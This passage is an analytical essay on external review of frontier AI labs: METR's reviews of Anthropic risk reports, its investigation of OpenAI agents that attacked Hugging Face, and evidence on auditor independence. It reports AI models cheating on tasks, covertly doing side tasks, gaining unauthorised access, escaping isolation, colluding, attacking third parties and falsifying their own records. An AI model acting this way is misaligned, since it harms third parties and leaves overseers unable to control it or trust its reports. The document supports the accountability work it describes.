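METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. Its conclusion relied heavily on the models' limited abilities, and this argument weakens as models become more capable.

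### Claude Opus 4.6 and the value of two published versions

On 11 February 2026, Anthropic shared a draft of its next sabotage report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6, with METR. METR received the full text, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to its questions. It sent Anthropic a draft of its own review on 25 February, and Anthropic returned a revised report on 3 March.

This time METR published a separate review of each version of the report. METR (2026) recommended the first review to readers because it covered the report as Anthropic originally sent it. That review listed eight significant and 15 minor issues. After Anthropic revised the report, METR dropped two significant and six minor issues. It published a list of the dropped issues, so readers could see what Anthropic had fixed, which they could not do in 2025.

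The two significant issues that were dropped both concerned Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic had assumed that dangerous goals would come mainly from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by earning rewards, though they might also arise in other stages of training. It also had not clearly explained which abilities a model would need for sabotage. A company can address such criticisms by rewriting a few pages, but the objections that called for new experiments remained.

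METR was concerned that Anthropic's alignment assessment might miss important misbehaviour. Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 runs while METR was measuring its abilities, compared with five for its predecessor, Opus 4.5, though METR had not checked the two models in the same way. In another set of long software tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs. This was far less serious than plotting a catastrophe, but METR suspected that an assessment that missed some misbehaviour could have missed worse. METR was again worried about evaluation awareness, because Anthropic relied heavily on artificial scenarios that a model might recognise as tests. It was unsure whether to accept Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the assessment.

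METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do. Most of Anthropic's case rested on a survey of 16 employees, in which reportedly none believed that Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher.

Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at following instructions to secretly complete a suspicious side task during ordinary work. It then told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably worse. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to think that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors.

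METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It said it was more confident in this conclusion because the public had already been using the model for weeks without major incidents. Reviewers who assess a model before release, when a warning would be most useful, don't have that evidence.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an early version of Opus 4.6 had already gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems in January 2026, during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic did not discover this until August, so it could not have told METR in March. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the open internet. The incident may therefore be better evidence about Anthropic's precautions than about the model's goals, but it was clearly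 relevant to a report on the risk that Claude would do harm.

In 2025, METR recommended that Anthropic put more effort into finding and recording incidents, so that a claim to have seen nothing worrying would carry more weight. Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents but missed the one from January. Staff came across the missing transcripts while collecting material to share with METR. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, of which an automated first pass flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. The wider search found no further incidents of similar severity. Having to share records with an outside reviewer can therefore expose a problem before the reviewer reads them, because staff must first gather and check them.

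### A survey that could not rule out danger

The survey of 16 employees was also central to the next report METR reviewed, which argued that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR began its work on 6 March 2026. It could read an internal review, some results of Anthropic's monitoring for faster AI progress, the survey's questions and details of Anthropic's follow-up with respondents. It could also use what it had learned privately about Opus 4.6 earlier that year.

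METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes several faults in Anthropic's survey of its employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero, yet Anthropic used the results to argue that the risk was very low.

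The survey's wording may also have nudged people towards reassuring answers. Anthropic told respondents that the survey was one of its main ways of deciding whether the model had reached a danger threshold, and it labelled the table containing the key question as covering abilities it did not expect to see soon. METR was also sceptical of such surveys in general, because its own randomised trials had given it reason to doubt that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work.

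Five of the 16 first gave more worrying answers. Three thought the model was likely to meet the standard, and two thought it already could. Anthropic contacted those five, but not the people whose first answers were reassuring, and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR saw only summaries of these conversations. It found no sign of strong pressure but noted that employees might find it harder to give an alarming answer in a conversation than in a survey.

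When METR later went back to the same survey with more information, it learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a "no", even though it thought this person had clearly been answering something different. METR had missed this in its March review, where it wrote that all five had changed their answers. A panel that reads a company's summary once, even carefully, can easily repeat the company's mistake.

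METR also objected to the structure of the argument. Anthropic had reasoned that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research. METR countered that AI could speed up research dramatically before reaching that point, for example by doing all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction. Anthropic had also treated models' ability to do AI research as an early sign of what they could do in other dangerous fields. METR thought this was probably right, but Anthropic had given no argument for it, and METR lacked the expertise to investigate it thoroughly.

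METR found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR still agreed with the conclusion, mainly because of its own tests of the model and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating any dangerous field of science. It would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's original evidence.

METR expected Anthropic to respond by acknowledging the missing answer and adding the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. On that basis, METR removed one significant and one minor issue from an updated review, though it again advised readers to consult the original (METR, 2026). The edits made the report more accurate but did not improve the survey behind it.

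### The August 2026 report

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026, covering the period to 15 July. It raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has eight main claims, compared with four in the case for Opus 4.6. In a section on the limits of its argument, Anthropic acknowledged that evaluation awareness might be more common than it believed, a point METR had pressed in both of its sabotage reviews.

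METR had only Anthropic's internal version of the risk report when it reviewed the misalignment section. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, called their work "relatively lightweight". They had agreed to do it before Anthropic announced that it would give independent evaluators more access. Anthropic redacted nothing from the review, which came out on 20 October. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments but did not change its conclusions.

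According to a heading in Thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. That would fit METR's earlier reviews. But reviewers who read only the report can judge little more than whether its argument is coherent, so their agreement should carry less weight than it did when they could question staff.

Two weeks later, on 5 November, METR reviewed the same report's section on automated research in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). For this review, Anthropic had given METR extensive private data. METR agreed that the models of mid-July had posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. A model can cross such a threshold while the risk is still low, because the threshold is meant to warn of danger ahead.

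METR's accompanying study of Anthropic found that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR attributed most of the increase to AI's own work on AI research. It had accused Anthropic in May of overlooking this kind of partial automation.

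According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. If so, the private data changed the reviewers' minds in a way that was awkward for the company, which is a good sign that they were not simply looking for confirmation. One METR employee, Ajeya Cotra, went further than the review, writing that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already. But some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk were redacted, including an analysis of what might slow the acceleration down. Although the review gave the public METR's most independent finding so far, the redactions meant that people could check less of the reasoning about what would happen next.

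### Reviewing the methods behind OpenAI's open-weight models

In 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a family of open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. A criminal could try to train such a model to help with biological or cyber attacks, and OpenAI could not stop them. OpenAI therefore trained the models for harmful purposes itself, to see whether someone else could make them dangerous enough to reach the level it calls "High" in fields such as biology or cybersecurity.

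Few outsiders could have repeated this work, because it required computing power and expertise that are rare outside the largest AI companies. OpenAI therefore asked outside experts to review its methods and results. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a review lasting several weeks, in which OpenAI shared its test records and details of the harmful training, and the reviewers recommended improvements.

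OpenAI changed its final training process in response to some of the recommendations and gave reasons for refusing others. It recorded the ones it accepted in the research paper and the system card, a public document about the models' safety. On 23 October 2025, METR, one of the reviewers, published its own summary of its recommendations and OpenAI's follow-up, according to METR's *Updates*.

OpenAI's arrangement had an advantage over Anthropic's because the reviewers commented while OpenAI could still change the experiment, whereas METR's comments on Anthropic's reports mostly led to changes in the text. Reasons for each refusal are also more useful than a count of remaining issues, because another expert can read them and disagree. But the reviewers still relied on OpenAI's own records. If OpenAI's engineers had trained the models less effectively than a determined attacker would, the reviewers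 could have noticed only from those records.

### Reviews of an argument

In all these cases, the company chose the claim and assembled most of the evidence. The reviewers' access and the company's power over what they published varied a good deal, as METR's five reviews of Anthropic's reports show.

| Subject and date of METR's review | What METR had besides the risk report | Anthropic's rights over the review |
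|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1, October 2025 | Internal review, sample test data, checklist answers, one interview | It could check for confidential material |
| Sabotage by Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | It could redact or veto |
| Automated research, May 2026 | Internal review, monitoring results, survey questions, evidence from the previous review | It could redact or veto |
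| Misalignment, October 2026 | Nothing further from Anthropic | It could redact or veto |
| Automated research, November 2026 | Extensive private data | It could redact, but METR could disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted text |

METR seems to have accepted Anthropic's overall risk rating every time. It is hard to know how much weight to give this record, because companies prefer to publish claims they can defend. The veto is probably a smaller problem than it looks, because Anthropic let METR say publicly that the spring reviews were under way, and people would have noticed if a review had never been published.

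A more serious limit is that METR could examine only what was in the argument or what it knew to ask about. It found missing steps, such as the possibility of partial automation, but it had no inventory of Anthropic's safety research, so it could not search for a project whose results contradicted the report. After finding faults in the side-task experiments, it also could not check other experiments at random for similar faults, as a portfolio panel might, and could only lower its trust in the rest slightly.

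An outside review can also miss something important because of the subjects it covers. The Next Web thought the most serious disclosure in the August 2026 report was that, for about 11 months, Anthropic had not run the filters meant to stop chemical and biological weapons misuse on its contractors' conversations with its models. METR's two reviews of that report covered misalignment and automated research. METR may have been right to stay out of a field in which it lacks expertise, but a reader who saw two outside reviews might assume that someone independent had checked the whole report.

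Some outsiders have tested companies' safeguards directly as well as reviewing written arguments. In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR recommended that Anthropic try to defeat its own monitoring. Later that month, METR announced that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October, an employee of METR and one from Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's monitoring and found several more. The companies did not know about these vulnerabilities, so reviewers probably could not have found them from the companies' descriptions of the systems.

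Reviewing a safety argument makes reviewers decide whether a particular danger is low, an advantage that a portfolio review may lack. METR could trace which claims that conclusion depended on and say which were weak. A panel reviewing a portfolio might find that a hundred safety projects were honest and competent and still not know whether the company's latest model was safe to use.

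## What could investigators establish in six days at OpenAI?

In August 2026, METR had to reconstruct an incident involving OpenAI's AI agents. It had much less time than in its reviews of Anthropic, where it had judged written arguments about possible harm. In July, OpenAI had been testing the agents on hacking exercises, some of which turned out to be impossible. According to METR, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

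### The terms

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked for METR under contract. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and started that evening. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back on 5–6 and 15–16 August. They could study the agents' records only in OpenAI's San Francisco offices, where they stayed until ten each night, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

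Three people working six long days have 18 person-days. In the earlier example of a panel with 120 projects, two readers would need about that much time just to read the summaries.

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. It said that an agent first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems on 26 June, and that the last serious attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. The investigators' task did not include checking whether agents had gained such access earlier.

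The two sides also agreed on seven questions. The investigators would find out which models took part and whether OpenAI used them for anything besides testing, what instructions the agents had, what they did, and how they reasoned. They would also ask whether the agents had hidden their actions, whether they had worked together, and whether the exercises had contributed to the bad behaviour.

OpenAI requested the question about the exercises. The other six resembled questions METR had published the day before the agreement, in a proposal described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. But the agreement left out three other topics from METR's proposal: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

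It also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and OpenAI's own inquiry and planned remedies. OpenAI kept its right to redact non-public information from the report.

### Reading more than people can read

The investigators relied mainly on a copy of the agents' main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and on the roughly 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and chain of thought. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A million tokens of ordinary English is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read.

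The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These agents searched every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face, tampering with records or considering whether to warn a human. For each kind, they picked out relevant passages and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another AI agent read the highest-rated passages and some random ones, then wrote an analysis. The investigators read selected passages themselves and checked what they could. They also talked in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

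METR took no payment, but the investigators used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI. That is roughly what DOE expects its scientific advisory committee and all its panels to cost in a year, excluding one staff post. OpenAI also raised the investigators' usage limit for the model from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the last.

The investigators had so much computing power that they could search faster than they could read the results. Their AI agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. On the last visit, they did not have time to absorb much of what three of the 12 searches had found.

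The analysis also contained errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. One AI agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR thought that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most such errors, but that people could not have done the work by hand in the time available.

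GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to accept the reasoning of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless-sounding description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked for a second look, another AI agent suggested that the first analysis might have been too severe, because other agents had approved the submission. Wijk told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was mostly "very credulous".

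The investigators also had reason to be cautious about the model's analysis, because about 5% of the agents in the attack had been running on the same model. They did not catch it lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed. Greenblatt had no strong reason to think it would sabotage the work, though he expects that future investigators will have to worry about this, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026).

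Using a competitor's model would reduce this risk, but OpenAI would have to let another company's system process its secret records. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's own computers could avoid that problem if it were capable enough.

### What changed between drafts

Each visit gave the investigators more material and led them to rewrite their report.

| Visit | Main material | What they could do with it | What they still lacked |
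|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts and part of the message board, then 200 more transcripts and the full board | Write a first draft, though the full board arrived late on the last day | Enough knowledge of how OpenAI had selected the data to draw confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so transcripts and the full board | Decode shared files, estimate when events happened and begin tracing messages to their writers | Transcripts covering most of the attack |
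| 15–16 August | About 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had | Reconstruct the agents' joint projects and discover falsified records | A small part of the agents' activity |

After the first visit, the investigators sent OpenAI a detailed request for broader data. They offered to continue without it as long as they could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted, saying it would need much more time to assemble everything.

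On the second visit, the investigators learned that OpenAI had found the transcripts by searching for signs of a break-in. To see what that search might have missed, they took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of each message's writer. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those. With so few messages, the true share that could be traced could plausibly have been anywhere from about 4% to 48%, but even at 48%, most of the activity would be missing.

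OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack. It traced 25% of them and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the activity. It then invited the investigators back to see a fuller set, selected with a simple search for agents that had used the message board.

The investigators tested the fuller set with another 100 random messages. They found the exact action that produced 93 of them and identified an agent that had probably written or generated six more. METR concluded that agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the messages. One miss in a sample of 100 can't quite establish that, since the true figure could still be about 95%, but the improvement was clearly large. METR estimated that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of the activity, because some had gaps or ended early.

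From the new material, the investigators also learned on their third visit that they had misunderstood "PHASEONE", a word in many messages. They had thought it was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was an agent's name, usually that of an agent that had sent others hundreds of assignments. Cotra told The Indian Express that they only learned how the agents had organised themselves on their last day in the office. If OpenAI had held them to the original two days, they would have published a report without some of its most important findings.

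### Firm findings and open doubts

The investigators could be fairly sure about behaviour that left many traces, such as the involvement of a large number of agents. They found that an unreleased research model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. They also found that the agents had discussed the rules of their task and recognised that attacking Hugging Face went beyond that task.

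METR found that the agents' main motive for breaking into Hugging Face seemed to be to learn how OpenAI scored the exercises. OpenAI had first reported that they did it to steal solutions, according to The Decoder. The agents could already produce correct answers, but they wrongly believed that an automated check would reject answers they had obtained by cheating. A company that accepted OpenAI's first explanation might have tried only to hide its answers better.

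On the question OpenAI had added, the investigators found that impossible exercises led agents to look for ways to cheat. The exercises' creators estimate that about 30–40% of the targets could not be broken into in the intended way.

The investigators had a harder time establishing that something had not happened. They found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did so. They also found little reasoning about deceiving people, but their searches could have missed a few serious examples among so many transcripts.

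False records added to this doubt. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, an agent had altered the record of a command or its result. The alterations that the investigators found were obvious, small tests, and more skilful ones would be harder to detect. The investigators' AI search had missed several cases of tampering that they found in other ways.

METR thought large-scale falsification unlikely because it would have expected to see some intermediate attempts, and it saw none. This is reasonable, though the agents might have hidden those attempts too.

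The message board had a similar weakness. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had gained enough control over the system that held it to change or delete messages fairly easily. METR thought they probably hadn't done so, but it had no transcripts from those days because OpenAI had set 13 July as the end date. The date limit therefore also made it harder to check the evidence about the period METR could examine.

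The investigators could check some of their other work against known answers. The transcripts did not give the time of each action, so the investigators estimated it from moments when an agent had looked up the time. They then hid some of the known times and tried to predict them. Half of the predictions were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was wrong by about nine hours. OpenAI also met a small request for the true times of 20 actions, which gave the investigators an independent check.

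The investigators had no such check on their explanations of why the agents behaved as they did. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore could not rerun the model in the same situation with one detail changed, such as making the exercise solvable, to see whether it still attacked Hugging Face.

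### How independent was it?

Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works, was one of the sharpest critics of the terms. He told The Indian Express that the outsiders had covered only a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important part. He thought the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems probably mattered more for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's site, Dwarkesh, also described that break-in as more concerning.

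OpenAI's report covers the full two months of the incident in 38 pages, compared with METR's 91 pages on mostly one week. Outsiders therefore have to rely mainly on OpenAI for the events that these critics most wanted someone independent to examine.

The question of a wider pattern has also become more pressing. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". This is an allegation by one side in a lawsuit, and the August investigation cannot help settle it.

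Critics also object to OpenAI's power over the process. The company set the dates, supplied the data and computing, redacted the report, and could decide whether to invite METR again. It also decided whether to admit investigators at all, because no government agency has both the authority and the expertise to investigate such an incident, according to Arnold and Llerena, two experts quoted by the news site Common Dreams.

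Not everyone accepts that protecting trade secrets requires such control. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, told The Indian Express that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about intellectual property.

The investigators defended the arrangement. They wrote that OpenAI had been very forthcoming, that its staff had made time for them during a busy period, and that bringing in outsiders early set an excellent precedent. OpenAI also let them publish findings that reflected badly on it, and twice gave them more data after they described gaps in their evidence. If OpenAI had wanted only a favourable report, it could have stopped after the first visit.

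But they admitted that the fear of deterring companies had influenced the drafting, which gives the critics some support. They did not say which judgement calls this affected, so readers cannot tell whether they only softened a few phrases or gave a serious problem less prominence.

Reviewers could reduce this pressure by asking a colleague who has no dealings with the company to compare the first and final drafts. The colleague could then tell readers whether the reviewers had softened any criticism without new evidence to justify it.

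The critics seem right that the scope was too narrow, but that is no reason to dismiss the findings on the seven agreed questions. The investigators tested their evidence and reported many of its weaknesses. However, they could not pursue a different question if they thought it mattered more.

### Looking for causes

METR proposes that AI companies systematically record incidents in which agents act against people's intentions, and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead the investigations or at least review them closely, according to The Decoder.

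These researchers would first establish what happened and how the agents reasoned. They would then look for the cause, for example by checking whether a particular round of training had rewarded similar behaviour, and assess whether the company's planned remedy would address it.

METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They would also interview staff, read complete transcripts, and use AI to search the training data for similar incidents. In an ablation test, the company would leave out part of the training data so investigators could see whether the behaviour changed.

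METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could provide basic facts sooner. In its narrower investigation at OpenAI, METR learned a good deal about what the agents had done, but it did not have permission to investigate how training had made them do it.

### The agreement with Anthropic

METR has since obtained much broader access at Anthropic, which promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside the company. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Their access is broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

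METR may publish its assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can redact only limited kinds of information, such as customer data, privileged information and certain details of how its models are built. Investigators with similar access at OpenAI might have found the missing transcripts themselves, instead of asking for them and waiting for another invitation.

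OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the AI research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the agreements but judged that they fell short of Altman's promise. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, though OpenAI acknowledged that the work would be narrower than METR had proposed, as Mother Jones reported.

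Apollo's terms would have improved the August investigation in some ways. Apollo has six people and four months, and OpenAI may not redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so. An employee could therefore help the assessors a great deal by describing a decision that nobody wrote down, yet readers might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

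METR had more time to study the speed of Anthropic's research. That study took 11 weeks, included interviews with staff, and was separate from METR's probe into the hacking incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company's many redactions made the study harder for others to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up their own AI development.

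### From one incident to a portfolio

The random-message test was much like checking a project inventory against computing bills. At OpenAI, 15 messages were enough to show that the first selection of transcripts had missed most of the attack, so a panel would have time for a similarly useful check even on a short visit.

A panel should also plan a second visit after writing a first draft. While drafting, the investigators found gaps that they could fill by requesting specific data. OpenAI had good reason to meet those requests after a public scandal, but a company undergoing a routine review might not comply. The panel should therefore secure the second visit, and the right to request more records, before it begins.

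AI could help a panel search thousands of records, but the panel should run only as many searches as its members have time to follow up. It should also test each search on known examples, since the search for tampering at OpenAI missed some.

Finding a flawed study would be harder in other ways. The investigators knew that an attack had happened and could search for words and dates connected with it. The agents' activity had been recorded automatically, and Hugging Face had published its own analysis, in which it counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. A misleading safety study may have no obvious date or victim, and its authors may have discussed their doubts in a meeting where nobody took notes.

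A narrow scope would also be harder to notice in a portfolio review. OpenAI had already spoken publicly about the break-in to its own systems, so critics could object to what it had excluded. If a company left out an unpublished project, outsiders might not know it existed.

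## Who chooses, pays and can compel the reviewers?

OpenAI decided who could investigate the Hugging Face attack, set the dates and could redact the report, but it did not pay the investigators. People could disagree about whether that review was independent because they had different parts of the arrangement in mind. Independence depends on who selects the reviewers, pays them, sets their scope, controls publication and can end their access. It also depends on where the reviewers used to work and where they hope to work next.

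### Choosing reviewers and setting their scope

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, which worries some experts, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. A company can gain from this choice even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose five evaluators study the same evidence and put the chance of a serious accident at 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. If the company knows roughly how strict each one is and picks the most lenient, the public sees an estimate of 1%, although the five average 3%. Checking the chosen evaluator's honesty would not reveal the problem.

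Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement to prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. These would stop a company from negotiating easier conditions, but it could still choose the most lenient auditor.

The scope of a review can matter as much as who selects the reviewers. At OpenAI, Apollo Research will assess four claims about whether models undermine the company's control over them. The claims are that training did not encourage such behaviour, that demanding tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers only the agreed claims and particular models and periods.

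METR will have more freedom in its own work at OpenAI. Under the terms that thezvi quotes, it can set its priorities and change its searches and experiments as it learns more, but only within one reinforcement learning run. If METR found signs that a problem had begun in an earlier run, it would probably need new permission to examine that run.

Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings. Thezvi thought this looked a lot like contract work. The work could still make OpenAI's models safer, but the public should not count it as the same kind of outside check as a published assessment.

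### Past employers and future ones

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that evaluate AI, wrote AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluation. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs at the reviewed company, past consulting and pending job offers. He also thinks the standard is too lenient about ties through family, friends and colleagues. The standard requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling them.

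Bak-Coleman illustrates these gaps with a hypothetical evaluator who used to own part of an AI company. He gives his shares to his sister, who still works there, and starts an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. During the evaluation, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary, plus equity to replace what he gave up. He worries that he would lose both the job and any further invitations if his report were critical.

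The example is extreme, and a gap in a standard is not evidence that any real evaluator has exploited it. But the omissions would be odd in other fields. DOE warns panel members in its conflict-of-interest form about people they have worked with in the past four years, and a former employer is usually a closer tie than a former co-author.

Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and audit organisations, in either direction. These would make a job offer less tempting during a review, because the reviewer could not accept it for some time. They would also shrink the supply of reviewers, since many people who know how advanced AI companies work learned it by working at one. As a compromise, recent employees could explain to the review team how a company works, but not write the review's conclusions.

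Rules about individuals also miss some conflicts of interest between organisations. According to thezvi, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire's leaders want something other than a quick sale. But an assessor whose client might still want to buy it has an unusual reason to keep that client happy, and a cooling-off period for employees would not remove that reason.

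### What happened when factories stopped choosing and paying their auditors

There is good evidence from another industry that payment by the reviewed company can bias an audit. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to have a yearly environmental audit. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, who visits in three seasons, measures pollution and reports to the state's regulator.

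Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly chose half of all 473 eligible plants in two heavily polluted regions to follow new rules. Each of these plants had to use an auditor the researchers assigned at random. The auditor received a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.

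Technicians from an independent agency also repeated some of the auditors' readings, arriving unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew that each reading had a 20% chance of being repeated. At the start of the second year, they learned that their pay would depend partly on how accurate they had been.

To measure how much auditors lied under the old rules, the researchers sent technicians to a random sample of those plants too. They found that auditors had falsely reported a reading below the legal limit in 29% of audits there. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, presumably because a result that looked too good might have attracted attention.

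Under the new rules, the rate at which auditors falsely reported that a plant met the standard fell by 80%, from 29% to about 6%. Average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for these plants, so an honest report put them at the greatest risk.

Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully where the plant did not choose or pay them, so the difference did not come from hiring more honest people. An AI company that defends its choice of reviewer by citing the reviewer's good character therefore only partly addresses the concern about bias.

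Under Gujarat's old system, an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator had to recertify each audit team every two years and could strike off a firm that reported inaccurately. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than Duflo and colleagues estimated a proper audit would cost at most plants, and some auditors evidently skipped some readings. Rotation and the threat of losing a licence are also commonly proposed for AI auditors, but in Gujarat they achieved little without someone to check the auditors' work.

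Finance provides similar evidence. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia's comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake.

### How far the factory evidence applies

The researchers introduced their changes in Gujarat together, so they could not tell how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment, repeat readings or pay for accuracy. Some evidence suggested that pay for accuracy helped in the second year, but it did not come from the experiment's random design. The researchers also warned that the results might not apply to other sectors.

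An invented example shows how the changes can reinforce one another. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $100,000 a year from a company and expects three more years of work, so an honest but damaging report would cost the auditor $300,000. An overseer rechecks 20% of audits, catches every false one it rechecks, and revokes the auditor's licence, which is worth $1 million. The expected penalty for lying is $200,000, so an auditor who cares only about money will lie. If someone other than the company assigns the auditors, the company can no longer take away those three years of work, and the same rechecks make honesty more profitable than lying.

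AI evaluators may be less biased than Gujarat's auditors were, because many of them chose the work out of worry about AI, and they publish under their own names for readers who know the field. But Duflo and colleagues mention research by Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. An idealistic evaluator who spends months among friendly engineers could likewise become biased without meaning to.

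The repeat readings, in which a technician measures the same chimney again, would be the hardest part of the reform to copy, because no instrument shows whether a safety study asked the right question. An overseer could still rerun a test from the company's records, or ask a second panel to judge the same files without seeing the first panel's report.

### Other ways to pay and assign reviewers

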